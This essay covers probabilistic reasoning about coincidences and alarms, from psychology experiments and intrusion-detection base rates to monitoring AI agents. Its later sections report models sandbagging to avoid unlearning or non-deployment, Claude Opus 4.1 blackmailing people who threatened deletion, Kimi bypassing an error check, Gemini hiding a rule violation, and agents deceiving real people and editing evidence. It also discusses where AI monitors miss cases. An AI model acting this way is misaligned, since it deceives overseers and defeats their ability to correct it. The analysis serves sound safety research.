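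The formula fits the students' judgments less well for extreme results. The students treated 87 heads much as they treated 63 males. If they were following the formula, their prior odds must have been about 500 billion times lower for psychic powers than for the drugs. But they also treated 63 heads much as they treated 59 males, which requires prior odds only six times lower. Differences between students may explain some of this discrepancy. Students who saw 87 heads may also have reasonably suspected a trick coin, an alternative that neither the questionnaire nor the formula included.

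### Birthdays and bombs

In a second experiment, 93 students rated how big a coincidence it would be to meet groups of people with certain birthdays. The model included the possibility that the guests at a party had been selected by date, using patterns such as a shared birthday, a shared month or the same day of different months. A pattern counts for more if fewer dates fit it. Four birthdays on 3 August are therefore a bigger coincidence than four on the 17th of different months, which are a bigger one than four scattered through January. The students ranked these groups in the same order. Their full ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the model's, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when Griffiths removed the extra weight given to narrow patterns.

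However, Griffiths had to decide which patterns to include and how much weight to give them. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.78. The model also failed on lists of unrelated dates, because it rated longer lists as less of a coincidence and the students rated them as more of one. When Griffiths asked another 73 students to explain their ratings, 23 said the dates were suspiciously evenly spread through the year, and one was impressed because a date matched her own birthday.

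In the third experiment, Griffiths showed 235 students 12 squares of dots, told them the dots showed where bombs had fallen on London, and asked how big a coincidence each map was. Nine maps had a cluster planted among random dots, and three were entirely random. The students had read that the bombs were equally likely to fall anywhere, so they weren't being asked whether somebody had aimed at the cluster. Their ratings rose when there were more bombs, when more of them were in the cluster, and when the cluster was tighter. Their ranking of the maps had a correlation of 0.965 with the likelihood ratio.

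This is impressive, but a correlation between rankings does not measure whether people react too strongly. Someone who found every map ten times as suspicious as they should would still put the maps in the same order as someone who judged them correctly. The correlations also use the average rating for each map or set of dates, which removes much of the error in individual judgements.

### Coincidences from real life

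Johansen and Osman (2020), in *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning*, used real coincidences. They asked 25 students to keep diaries for five weeks, which produced 102 coincidences. One student had seen a blond English boy in a restaurant in New Zealand and later met him at a gym in Guildford. Another had woken up at the weekend at almost exactly the time of their weekday alarm.

Another 33 students then rated 97 of these events for how coincidental they were, how likely they were to be due to chance and how likely they were to have a causal connection. The boy from New Zealand usually came top and the weekend waking came bottom, presumably because people know that sleep becomes a habit. The ratings for coincidence and chance, averaged over the students, had a correlation of 0.90, partly because "a coincidence" often just means something that happened by chance.

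In the next experiment, some of the 40 participants were asked to assume that each event was due to chance and estimate how likely it was to occur. The more coincidental an event seemed, the less likely they thought it was, with a correlation of −0.85. The best coincidences were therefore events that people thought chance would rarely produce but still put down to chance. These two judgements are consistent, though people who transpose the conditional confuse them. Different participants made each judgement, so the experiment doesn't prove that any one person distinguished between them.

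Johansen and Osman conclude that noticing coincidences is a useful part of a rational search for causes. Believers are too quick to accept a new cause and sceptics too quick to dismiss it, whereas a curious enquirer treats the coincidence as a possible sign of an undiscovered cause and looks for more evidence. On this view, false alarms are a by-product of a sound method. Griffiths adds that false alarms become more common as knowledge improves, because someone who already knows most of the real causes has few left to find.

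The experiments show that people's judgements are coherent, but they cannot show whether the judgements are right, because nobody knows the true probability of meeting the boy from New Zealand again. Individuals were also much less consistent than the group. The balance of belief between cause and chance accounted for 70% of the variation in the average coincidence ratings, but only about 26% for a typical participant. The lower figure is more relevant to a hunch about a ward, which usually comes from one or two people.

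### Surprise as simplicity

Dessalles (2008), in *Coincidences and the Encounter Problem*, explains surprise without using probabilities. He proposes that an event is surprising if it is easier to describe than to produce:

$$U = C_w - C,$$

where *C<sub>w</sub>* is the length, in bits, of the shortest instructions for producing the event, given how the person thinks the world works, and *C* is the length of its shortest description. Children in a car get excited when the odometer reaches 66,666 km but not when it reaches 67,426. Producing 66,666 seems to require five separate digits, but describing it requires only one digit and an instruction to repeat it. The difference is four digits, or 13.3 bits.

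The same idea explains why two colleagues from Paris are amazed to meet in a small village in Guatemala. A chance meeting is most surprising when the place needs a long description, as the village does, and the person needs only a short one, as a familiar colleague does.

This is very close to the score Dembski and Ewert use to infer design, which is an outcome's improbability in bits minus the length of its description. But surprise can be badly misleading as evidence. Any car driven far enough must pass 66,666 km, so seeing that number on the odometer is evidence only of the distance driven.

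Dessalles also uses the idea to explain the psychologist Ruma Falk's 1989 finding that people are more impressed by coincidences that involve themselves. A coincidence that happens to someone else takes longer to describe, because the description must include who it happened to. Picking one person out of 1,000 acquaintances takes about 10 bits, which reduces the surprise as much as if the event were 1,000 times more probable. A search correction for 1,000 acquaintances would have the same effect, although Dessalles stresses that his account doesn't involve counting alternatives.

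It may be partly reasonable to be more impressed by your own coincidences than by other people's. A friend's story reaches you because it is remarkable, and you would have heard a different friend's story if the coincidence had happened to them instead, but your own experiences weren't selected that way. Still, two people who know all the same facts should reach the same conclusion. The New Jersey lottery's double winner may have been more amazed than anyone who read about her, but her wins were no better evidence of a rigged lottery for her than for them.

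### Where judgement goes wrong

People have mistaken ideas about what chance looks like. When they try to make up a random series of heads and tails, they switch from one to the other about 60% of the time instead of 50%, according to Griffiths and Tenenbaum's earlier paper. Someone who thought coins behaved like this would put the probability of ten heads in a row at about 1 in 7,600, when it is 1 in 1,024. They would therefore overestimate the evidence for a double-headed coin by a factor of more than seven.

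People also underestimate how quickly opportunities for a match accumulate. Griffiths cites research by Robert Matthews and Susan Blackmore, who found that people expect the group size needed for an even chance of a match to grow in proportion to the number of possible values. In fact, it grows with the square root of that number. If there were 36,500 possible birthdays instead of 365, a group of about 225 would have an even chance of a shared birthday, not the 2,300 that proportional growth would imply.

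These errors might explain belief in the paranormal, because people who underestimate chance will see more events that seem to need another explanation. NZ Skeptics' *Mind Over Matter?* (1991) describes experiments at Bristol University in which believers did worse than disbelievers on tasks about randomness. Griffiths, however, describes research results on this hypothesis as mixed.

Researchers also disagree about whether seeing patterns in randomness is linked to belief in conspiracy theories. Jan-Willem van Prooijen, Karen Douglas and Clara De Inocencio reported in 2018 that people who saw patterns in random coin tosses were more likely to believe in conspiracies and the supernatural. But in three studies published in 2015, Sebastian Dieguez, Pascal Wagner-Egger and Nicolas Gauvrit had found that believers in conspiracies judged randomness as accurately as everyone else. Believing in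 a conspiracy may also lead people to see more patterns. In one of van Prooijen and colleagues' experiments, changing how strongly people believed a particular conspiracy theory changed how many patterns they saw in world events.

If Dieguez and colleagues are right, conspiracy believers overestimate how likely a plot was to begin with. Griffiths and Tenenbaum similarly argue that people draw false conclusions from coincidences because they overestimate how plausible new causes are.

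In 2008 Evelyn Rosset argued that people assume actions are intentional by default and have to make an effort to override that assumption. She reported that people who had to decide quickly whether an ambiguous action, such as setting a house on fire, was deliberate or accidental were more likely to call it deliberate than people who had more time. Judging a one-line description in a hurry is very different from investigating deaths for months, but an initial suspicion may influence which deaths investigators look at.

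Griffiths suggests that the habit of believing in hidden causes may be left over from childhood. Small children have good reason to take coincidences seriously, because they have yet to discover many of the causes around them and their world is run by adults whose powers they don't understand. Sim and Xu (2013), in *Infants' Early Understanding of Coincidences*, found signs of this at eight months. Twenty infants watched balls fall out of a box that held six colours. They looked for an average of 13.7 seconds when four balls were the same colour and 10.2 seconds when all four were different, a modest effect (*d* = 0.42). Another 20 infants, who watched an experimenter take the balls from her pocket instead, looked longer when the colours were different.

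Sim and Xu stress that the two exact sequences were equally probable, at 1 in 1,296 each. But four balls of any one colour have a probability of about 0.5%, compared with 28% for four different colours, so the rarer kind of result might simply have surprised the infants.

Someone can be good at ranking coincidences and still badly wrong about what caused them. Suppose two hospital managers agree that deliberate harm would make ward A's cluster of deaths 1,000 times more probable than chance would, and ward B's cluster only ten times more probable. Both will investigate ward A first. But a manager who starts with odds of 1 to 100 that somebody is harming patients there will conclude that murder is ten times as likely as chance, while one who starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 will conclude that chance is 100 times as likely as murder. The more sceptical manager could also wrongly decide that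 a 1% chance of murder is too low to justify checking the records.

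## What several alarms about one machine show

Computer security teams face the hospital managers' problem thousands of times a day. Monitoring software raises an alarm when activity on a machine resembles an intruder's, and the team has to decide whether to investigate. A real intrusion is a case of deliberate design. A false alarm may be due to chance, or to a shared cause such as a badly configured program that sets off several alarms at once.

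Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson (1999) showed this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using an imaginary site with a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.00002. The table gives the share of alarms that are real under his assumptions. That share depends on the detection rate (the share of intrusions that raise an alarm) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that do).

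| False alarm rate | Real alarms if the detection rate is 100% | Real alarms if it is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |

(Axelsson's text misprints the two thirds in the top row as 0.66% instead of 66%.) The detection rate makes little difference, but the false alarm rate makes a large one because nearly all the records are harmless and each could set off a false alarm.

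Axelsson also counted every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 then means 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He thought that with so many false alarms, nobody would care when the alarm went off.

More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) still found no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks.

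### Two detectors and a backup program

Suppose that two detectors monitor every session on a machine, one through its network traffic and the other through its files. At Axelsson's base rate, 1 in 50,000 sessions contains an intrusion. If each detector has a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, an alarm from either has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.001, or 700. One alarm reduces the odds against an intrusion from 49,999 to 1 to about 71 to 1, which means the probability of an intrusion is about 1.4%.

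Szolovits (1999), in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*, explains how to add the other alarm. If the two detectors are conditionally independent, we can multiply the prior odds by both likelihood ratios. This gives odds of 9.8 to 1 in favour of an intrusion, or a probability of 91%.

But suppose many of the false alarms come from a backup program that copies thousands of files across the network at night, which looks suspicious to both detectors. When one raises a false alarm, there is now a 50% chance that the other does too. The table shows what to expect in ten million sessions.

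| | All sessions | One detector raises an alarm | Both do, if independent | Both do, with the backup program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 200 | 140 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmless sessions | 9,999,800 | 10,000 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Share that are intrusions | 0.002% | 1.4% | 91% | 1.9% |

As with two cot deaths in one family, the strength of the evidence depends on the probability of the second event given the first. When the backup program is running, the second alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, so it adds almost no evidence of an intrusion. Two alarms make an intrusion more likely than not only if less than about 1% of one detector's false alarms are accompanied by a false alarm from the other.

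The best response to a fault like this is to fix it. In *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis and clustering*, Al-Mamory and Zhang trace false alarms to their root causes, most of which are not attacks, and argue that removing those causes makes later alarms more reliable. Once somebody reconfigures the backup program, two alarms are again strong evidence of an attack.

Szolovits wrote his note after seeing a detector's report with the line "Certainty: 60", by which the designer meant that 60% of such alarms would be real. He objected that designers cannot know this, because they don't know where people will use the detector. In his example, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 100 means only a 1% chance of an intrusion on a student's computer with a slow dial-up connection, but a 98% chance on a computer belonging to the university's IT staff just after angry hackers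 there have announced an attack.

Reports like this are also hard to combine. A certainty of 60% implies a likelihood ratio of about 150 if the designer assumed a base rate of 1%, but only 1.5 if the designer assumed 50%. Someone who receives two such reports can't work out what they show together without knowing the base rate each designer assumed.

### Counting alarms in harmless sessions

Security teams can easily measure how often false alarms occur together. They take many sessions they know to be harmless, pick out those in which one detector raised an alarm, and count how often the other did too. In a million harmless sessions, the first detector should raise about 1,000 alarms. If the detectors are independent, the second will also raise an alarm in about one of those 1,000 sessions. With the backup program, it will do so in about 500.

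Small samples can be falsely reassuring. In 10,000 harmless sessions, the first detector will raise only about ten alarms. Even if the other detector also raises an alarm in 25% of such cases, there is a 6% chance that it will raise none in those ten. To be reasonably confident that the true rate of shared false alarms is below 1% of the first detector's false alarms, a team would need about 300 false alarms from the first detector and none from the other in the same sessions, which takes around 300,000 harmless sessions.

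It is also hard to be sure that the sessions are harmless. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about an alert filter that needs an attack-free period for calibration. At the base rate used here, 300,000 ordinary sessions would contain about six intrusions, and about three of those would set off both detectors. If the detectors are independent, only about 0.3 harmless sessions would be expected to do the same. A team that assumed every session was harmless would therefore overestimate the dependence by a factor of about ten, and might dismiss the next real intrusion as routine. The team could check its assumption by examining the three or four sessions that set off both detectors by hand.

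### An hour or a month

Even without a shared cause, two alarms a month apart are much weaker evidence than two in the same hour. Suppose each session lasts an hour, the machine is always in use, and an intrusion ends within one session. Each detector then raises a false alarm once every 1,000 hours on average. After one detector raises an alarm, investigators check whether the other raises one within a fixed window.

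| Window | Chance of a false alarm from the other detector | Probability of an intrusion after both alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 day | 2.4% | 29% |
| 1 week | 15% | 6% |
| 30 days | 51% | 2% |

With a window of 30 days, chance produces about as many pairs of false alarms as the backup program did.

These figures assume that the investigators know only that both alarms fell within the window. They can judge the evidence more accurately if they look at the exact times, since a second alarm three weeks after the first is no evidence of an intrusion that lasted an hour. If they try all four windows and report the one that looks most suspicious, they need to correct for that search, just as someone would after scanning a year of hospital deaths for the worst month.

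A window can also be too short, because many real attacks have several stages. The right length depends on how quickly an attack sets off its alarms compared with how often harmless alarms occur, so the false alarm rate alone isn't enough to determine it.

### Grouping and ranking alerts

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines alert correlation as the automated grouping of alerts that are related in meaning and time into hypotheses about an incident. Hundreds of alerts can become a single incident this way. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) distinguishes correlation from deciding which incidents to look at first and from judging whether an incident is real. Grouped alerts don't necessarily indicate a real incident, since 300 of them may belong together only because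 they all came from the backup program.

In *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres*, Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues (2025) link alerts that share a username or network address and occur within a set time of one another. The time limit varies with the type of attack. For alerts that share an address, it ranges from 3 seconds for one kind of website scan to 100 seconds for commands sent to a compromised web server.

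In a test on simulated attacks against a small company, the method produced groups in which, on average, 82% of the alerts came from the same step of an attack, compared with 30% when alerts were grouped by time alone. Most of that advantage came from one type of attack that produced far more groups than any other. Without that type, the figures were 99.9% and 95.7%. The figures cover only groups that captured attacks, so they do not show how often a group is a false alarm.

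Eckhoff and colleagues suggest ignoring addresses that appear in so many alerts that they tie unrelated machines together. One example is the address of a proxy server through which many computers reach the internet. The proxy server is like the power grid that supplied all the landlord's buildings along with the rest of the town.

The number of alerts can also mislead when an attack is real. In the same data, 1.7 million of the 2.7 million alerts came from a scan that tries huge numbers of web addresses, so they are not 1.7 million independent pieces of evidence.

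Uetz and colleagues compared counting all the alerts about a machine with counting only the different kinds. They reasoned that a harmless misconfiguration tends to set off the same one or two rules repeatedly, while an attack with several stages is more likely to set off many different ones. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Using a one-hour window, counting the different kinds averaged 0.87 across eight sets of alerts, while counting all alerts averaged 0.72.

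The length of the window mattered here too. Counting the different kinds of alert scored 0.73 with a one-minute window and 0.85 with a one-day window. Counting all alerts worked best over one minute, scoring 0.81, perhaps because it picks up short bursts.

A weighted combination of five methods did better, at 0.92. In one set with 44 real alerts out of 9,186, it placed 43 of them in the top tenth. This helps an analyst who has time to read only a tenth of the alerts, but about 95% of those she reads will still be false. Some of the accuracy also depends on alerts that arrive later. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75. Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth came from a working company's network, but the researchers staged the attack themselves.

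### A thousand alerts at OpenAI

Some companies now monitor AI systems in a similar way. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the AI agents that write code for its staff. A language model reads the record of each session, which OpenAI calls a trajectory, and passes any suspicious records to human reviewers.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitoring system covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest-level alert, which is meant for rare and more serious conduct such as coherent scheming.

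The 1,000 alerts are not independent pieces of evidence about the agents. In one case, an agent kept trying to get around a restriction after a system had denied it access, and OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this. Changing the wording reduced similar incidents but did not eliminate them. Any other sessions that used the old wording shared this cause.

The absence of alerts at the highest level is harder to interpret. Axelsson saw no cause for concern when a monitor raises no alarm, because on his figures a record without an alarm has at least a 99.998% chance of being harmless, whatever the detection rate. But the chance is that high almost entirely because intrusions are rare, and it would be about the same with the monitor switched off. With a detection rate of 70%, his site would still miss about four intrusions a week.

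OpenAI says it cannot yet measure with confidence how much misconduct its monitor misses in ordinary use. Suppose five serious cases had occurred, and the monitor had the same independent chance of catching each. If that chance were 70%, the probability of missing all five would be 0.2%, so the lack of alerts would be strong evidence that there were not five such cases. If it were 10%, the probability would be 59%, and the lack of alerts would be very weak evidence.

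The probability of missing all five cases also depends on whether the misses are independent. If they are, it is 0.2%. But the monitor might always catch seven of ten equally likely kinds of misconduct and never catch the other three. Its average detection rate would still be 70%, but if all five cases were of the same kind, the probability of missing them all would be 30%.

Tarre reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. If there were 20 of these, for example, that would be good evidence that the monitor catches more than 85% of such cases. But people had noticed all of these cases without the monitor's help, and the serious ones may be harder to notice.

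Adding another monitor might not help much if it is also a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that these models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that their mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Two independent monitors that each miss 30% of serious cases would together miss 9%. But if the second misses 80% of the cases that the first misses, they would together miss 24%. For the same reason, two alarms about the same session are weaker evidence when the monitors are similar.

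### When to investigate

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, treat the decision to respond to an alarm as a question of cost. If ignoring an intrusion costs *C* times as much as responding to a false alarm, it is worth responding whenever

$$\text{posterior odds of an intrusion} > \frac{1}{C}.$$

In their main example *C* is 500, so the threshold probability is about 0.2%. The probability of an intrusion is well over that after one alarm from the detectors above (1.4%) and after two alarms while the backup program is running (1.9%). In ten million sessions, responding to every alarm from one detector would mean 10,000 wasted investigations, but ignoring those alarms would miss 140 intrusions, which would cost as much as 70,000 wasted investigations.

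Ulvila and Gaffney also ask whether to respond when only one of two independent detectors raises an alarm. They take their base rate from a test meant to imitate an Air Force base's network, in which 43 of 660,000 sessions in a day were attempted intrusions. At that rate, responding to an alarm from either detector is best. With two detectors of equal quality, waiting for both is better only if fewer than about 1 in 4 million sessions are intrusions.

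All this assumes there are enough people to investigate. A team that can check only about 100 of the ten million sessions should start with those where both detectors raised an alarm. If the detectors are independent, there will be about 108 of these, and 98 will be intrusions.

Concluding that a particular person meant harm requires much stronger evidence than deciding to investigate. If wrongly accusing an employee is ten times as bad as failing to identify a guilty one, the odds of guilt need to be better than 10 to 1. Two independent alarms make the odds of an intrusion 9.8 to 1, which falls just short even if nobody else could have been responsible.

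An alarm can also correctly identify the activity it was meant to detect when that activity has a legitimate business explanation. This was true of 49% of alerts at the security centre that Dhananjeyan and U cite. Suppose two detectors report that an engineer has copied 10,000 files to an outside server. They may make it almost certain that she did, but she would have set off both alarms whether she was stealing the files or moving them to a new supplier for her manager. A third detector that reported the same copying would not help to decide between these explanations, but an email from her manager asking her to move the files would.

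## Whether a machine's pattern of odd behaviour was intended

An engineer who copies 10,000 files to an outside server has some purpose, even if investigators do not yet know what it is. It is less clear what it would mean for an AI agent to intend to steal the files, since nobody knows whether such systems have minds. Investigators can still ask whether the behaviour depends on what it achieves. A chess program attacks a queen when this helps it win, and plays another move when the attack would lose. In this sense, a machine's behaviour is intended if it changes when its consequences for some goal change.

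*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate alarming behaviour by AI models, treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does in many different situations. It also distinguishes a mistake, where a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where the system knowingly goes against the user's wishes.

A behaviour can look purposeful and still be a habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation.

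### Scoring worse than chance

Suppose a patient claims to have lost his memory. An examiner shows him 100 pictures, then pairs each with a new one and asks which he saw before. If he remembers nothing, he will get about 50 right by guessing, and the probability that he gets 35 or fewer is about 0.2%. A score that low therefore suggests he recognised many of the pictures and avoided choosing them.

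A score of 65 or more is as improbable by guessing as a score of 35 or less, but someone faking memory loss would not aim for it. How strongly a low score suggests faking depends on how many answers he deliberately gets wrong. If he recognises 30 of the pictures, gets those wrong on purpose and guesses the rest, a score of exactly 35 is about 110 times as probable as it would be by guessing alone. If he does the same with 50 pictures, it is only 2.3 times as probable, because he would usually score about 25. If the number he deliberately gets wrong is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a score of 35 is about 23 times as probable as it would be by guessing alone.

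The American psychologist Loren Pankratz and two colleagues described a test like this in 1975 for patients who claimed to be deaf, and psychologists have since used it widely to check claims of memory loss. A very low score also has innocent explanations. The patient may have thought he should point to the new picture, or the examiner may have reversed the answer key. Even a patient who did hear the sounds or recognise the pictures may not be lying, since some patients seem sincerely unaware of what they can still perceive.

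The same test could expose sandbagging, which is when a language model deliberately does badly. But a model may score worse than chance without trying to if the designers of a question set kept only the questions that a similar, earlier model got wrong.

A model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, may have no reason to score below chance. Researchers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 a mathematics test and a document describing what would happen if it got more than 50% of the arithmetic right. Its developers would not deploy it and would train it to forget arithmetic. In one run, R1's written reasoning included a plan to answer five questions correctly and five incorrectly. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about a quarter right, and a check for below-chance scores would not flag a score of 50%.

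The researchers made a better comparison by reversing the rule, so that a low score would have the bad consequences. R1 then scored below 50% in only 5 of 432 runs. Inability was therefore a poor explanation for its low scores under the original rule, but the comparison did not show whether R1 was trying to avoid the consequences or thought the user wanted it to do badly.

### Reading the reasoning, then changing the test

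*Model Incrimination*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, sets out a method for investigating whether a model's odd behaviour was intended. The researchers built six environments, or simulated tasks, in which AI agents do things that look alarming. They first read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, to find possible explanations. They then changed the environment in ways that would affect the behaviour differently depending on which explanation was right. They needed this second step because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour.

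One of the cases in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* involves Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi had to add an automatic error check to some software and save the change. The software was already full of errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by getting around the check instead of fixing the errors. In its reasoning, Kimi often remarked on how much work the errors would be to fix.

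Kimi used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never recommended leaving the errors alone when the researchers described the same situation from the outside, although it should sometimes have done so if it had mistakenly thought this was right. Its behaviour was therefore intended in the sense that it depended on how much effort it saved.

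It was harder to find out whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. The researchers let it choose how thoroughly someone would review its work, reasoning that a model with something to hide would prefer a narrow review that missed the workaround. Kimi was no more likely to choose the narrow review after using the workaround than after fixing the errors. This is some evidence of innocence, but Kimi may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to break a rule but not to cover it up. The researchers concluded that Kimi was lazy and found no substantial evidence that it was misaligned.

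The post also lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In 86% of runs of one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. When researchers removed an instruction to consider how the situation affected its ability to pursue its goals, the rate fell to 18%. But 18% is still high, and the instruction may have increased blackmail by making the model act on its goals. We also can't use the list to estimate how often alarming behaviour is innocent, because the cases were chosen to show that it can be.

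Changing one thing at a time can also miss a real cause. Researchers asked Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot model, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to monitor and target an ethnic minority, and Kimi added a warning in 65% of runs. Changing the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%. But after the researchers removed most of the other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. Someone who ran only the first comparison might have concluded that the country did not matter.

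Kimi's warnings also depended on who would receive the email. It warned the company's board in 88% of runs, new investors in 65%, a regulator in 23% and the landlord in 11%. A reflex triggered by reading about surveillance would not vary this much. The rates suggest that Kimi's warnings were related to protecting people about to make a financial decision.

### The dispute over o3

The OpenAI model o3 also sandbags in some versions of the mathematics test, and researchers disagree about why.

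The researchers who tested R1 thought the cause was confusion. In its reasoning, R1 often treated the document about high scores as a hint that the user wanted it to do badly. The researchers tried two ways of correcting this. In one, they deleted a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, marked the passage about consequences as a comment for developers, and lengthened the document. In the other, they moved the passage to a log of past edits, with a note that the policy still applied but that the model was not supposed to see it. Each change largely eliminated sandbagging in both models, even though a high score would still have prevented their deployment.

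Bronson Schoen and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about o3 in 2025. They varied the consequences of a high score and found that o3 sandbagged when it would lose its chance of deployment or its knowledge of arithmetic, but not when the consequences were unrelated to either. If o3 had taken any strange remark about high scores as an instruction to do badly, it should have sandbagged when the consequences were unrelated too.

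The researchers who favoured confusion as the explanation replied that o3 might have been confused only when the consequences concerned deployment. In those cases the user says the aim is to see whether o3 can be deployed, while the document says a high score will prevent deployment, and the two seem to conflict. Unrelated consequences create no such conflict. Schoen then produced results from prompts that did not mention deployment. With many of these, o3 still sandbagged when a high score would lead to unlearning or prevent its deployment, and it never did so significantly when the consequences were unrelated. His critics accepted that this answered their objection, and said they regretted writing that confusion explained nearly all of o3's sandbagging.

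Schoen also thought that his critics' two changes to the test proved very little, because with enough changes someone could probably stop even a model trained to sandbag from doing so. The critics replied that they had developed both changes on R1 and then tried them on o3 without adjustment. That is a good answer to the charge that they had searched for a change that happened to work. But a model can more easily overlook or dismiss a passage in a longer document or an old log, so the same changes might also stop a model that was sandbagging to avoid the consequences.

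Confusion could explain some of the runs and purpose others. Suppose o3 sandbags in 10% of runs, in 7% because it misunderstands the user and in 3% to avoid the consequences. If clearer instructions eliminate only the misunderstandings, there is still a 22% chance of seeing no sandbagging in the next 50 runs, which could wrongly suggest that confusion explained all of it. Schoen claims only that confusion is not the whole explanation.

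The most informative experiment would make the user's wishes unmistakable and vary only the consequences, so that confusion about those wishes could not explain any difference in the scores. One result for R1 comes close to meeting the first condition. When the researchers told it that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability, it still sandbagged in 50 of 143 runs. In many of these, it acknowledged the request in its reasoning and then argued for not following it, in one case because it had to avoid doing too well in order to be deployed. This looks at least as much like intent as like a failure of the clarification, which is how the researchers interpreted it.

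*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* argues that confusion is also not enough to explain a case involving Google's Gemini 3. The model's instructions strictly prohibited it from doing arithmetic itself and told it to convert currencies with a calculation tool. When the tool failed to return a number, Gemini worked out the final amount itself in 16 of 20 runs, and none of its answers disclosed that anything had gone wrong. Gemini might have been unsure what to do when the tool failed, but the post argues that this would not explain why it hid what it had done.

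Silence is weak evidence of hiding something, because a model that usually gives the answer without discussing its tools would also have been silent. Gemini's reasoning is more suspicious. In some runs it planned to do the calculation "silently" and discussed what an evaluator could see. However, these passages come from several versions of the test, and the post gives no count of them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar case in which the violations stopped when Gemini was told what to do if its tool failed. This shows that the gap in the instructions mattered, but a model that breaks a rule only when it has no easy alternative may still know that it is breaking it.

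### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in a cybersecurity exercise had been acting against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

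Mythos 5 had 43 of the 122 runs, or 35%. If the 19 actions were independent and equally likely in every run, the probability of Mythos 5 taking at least 17 of them would be about 1 in 660,000. But AISI says that the actions "were not separate incidents", and that most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so it makes more sense to count runs. Nine of the ten runs with unauthorised actions were Mythos 5's, and the probability of at least nine is about 1 in 3,000 if all runs were equally risky. Counting each action separately exaggerates the improbability by a factor of more than 200.

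Even the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Still, Mythos 5 seems to have been more prone to this behaviour than the other models, taking unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of the other models' 79 runs.

The agents' behaviour also had several shared, unintended causes. AISI had given them internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and some of the prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. These causes do not easily explain why Mythos 5 stood out, unless its runs had most of the faulty prompts. They also do not explain everything it did, since some agents took unauthorised actions even when they had the instructions they needed.

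The most persistent agent had been using false identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. These edits are the strongest evidence of purpose. They could help only by changing what people believed, so a fixed habit is a poor explanation for them. But AISI is not certain when the agent understood that the people were real. The agent may have intended to deceive them while treating them as characters in an exercise.

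Anthropic has tried to answer the same question about four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic at first said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

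Investigators restarted Mythos 5 partway through one of the attacks, after editing the evidence it would see. Making it clearer that the systems were real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had attacked mainly because it believed nobody could get hurt, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

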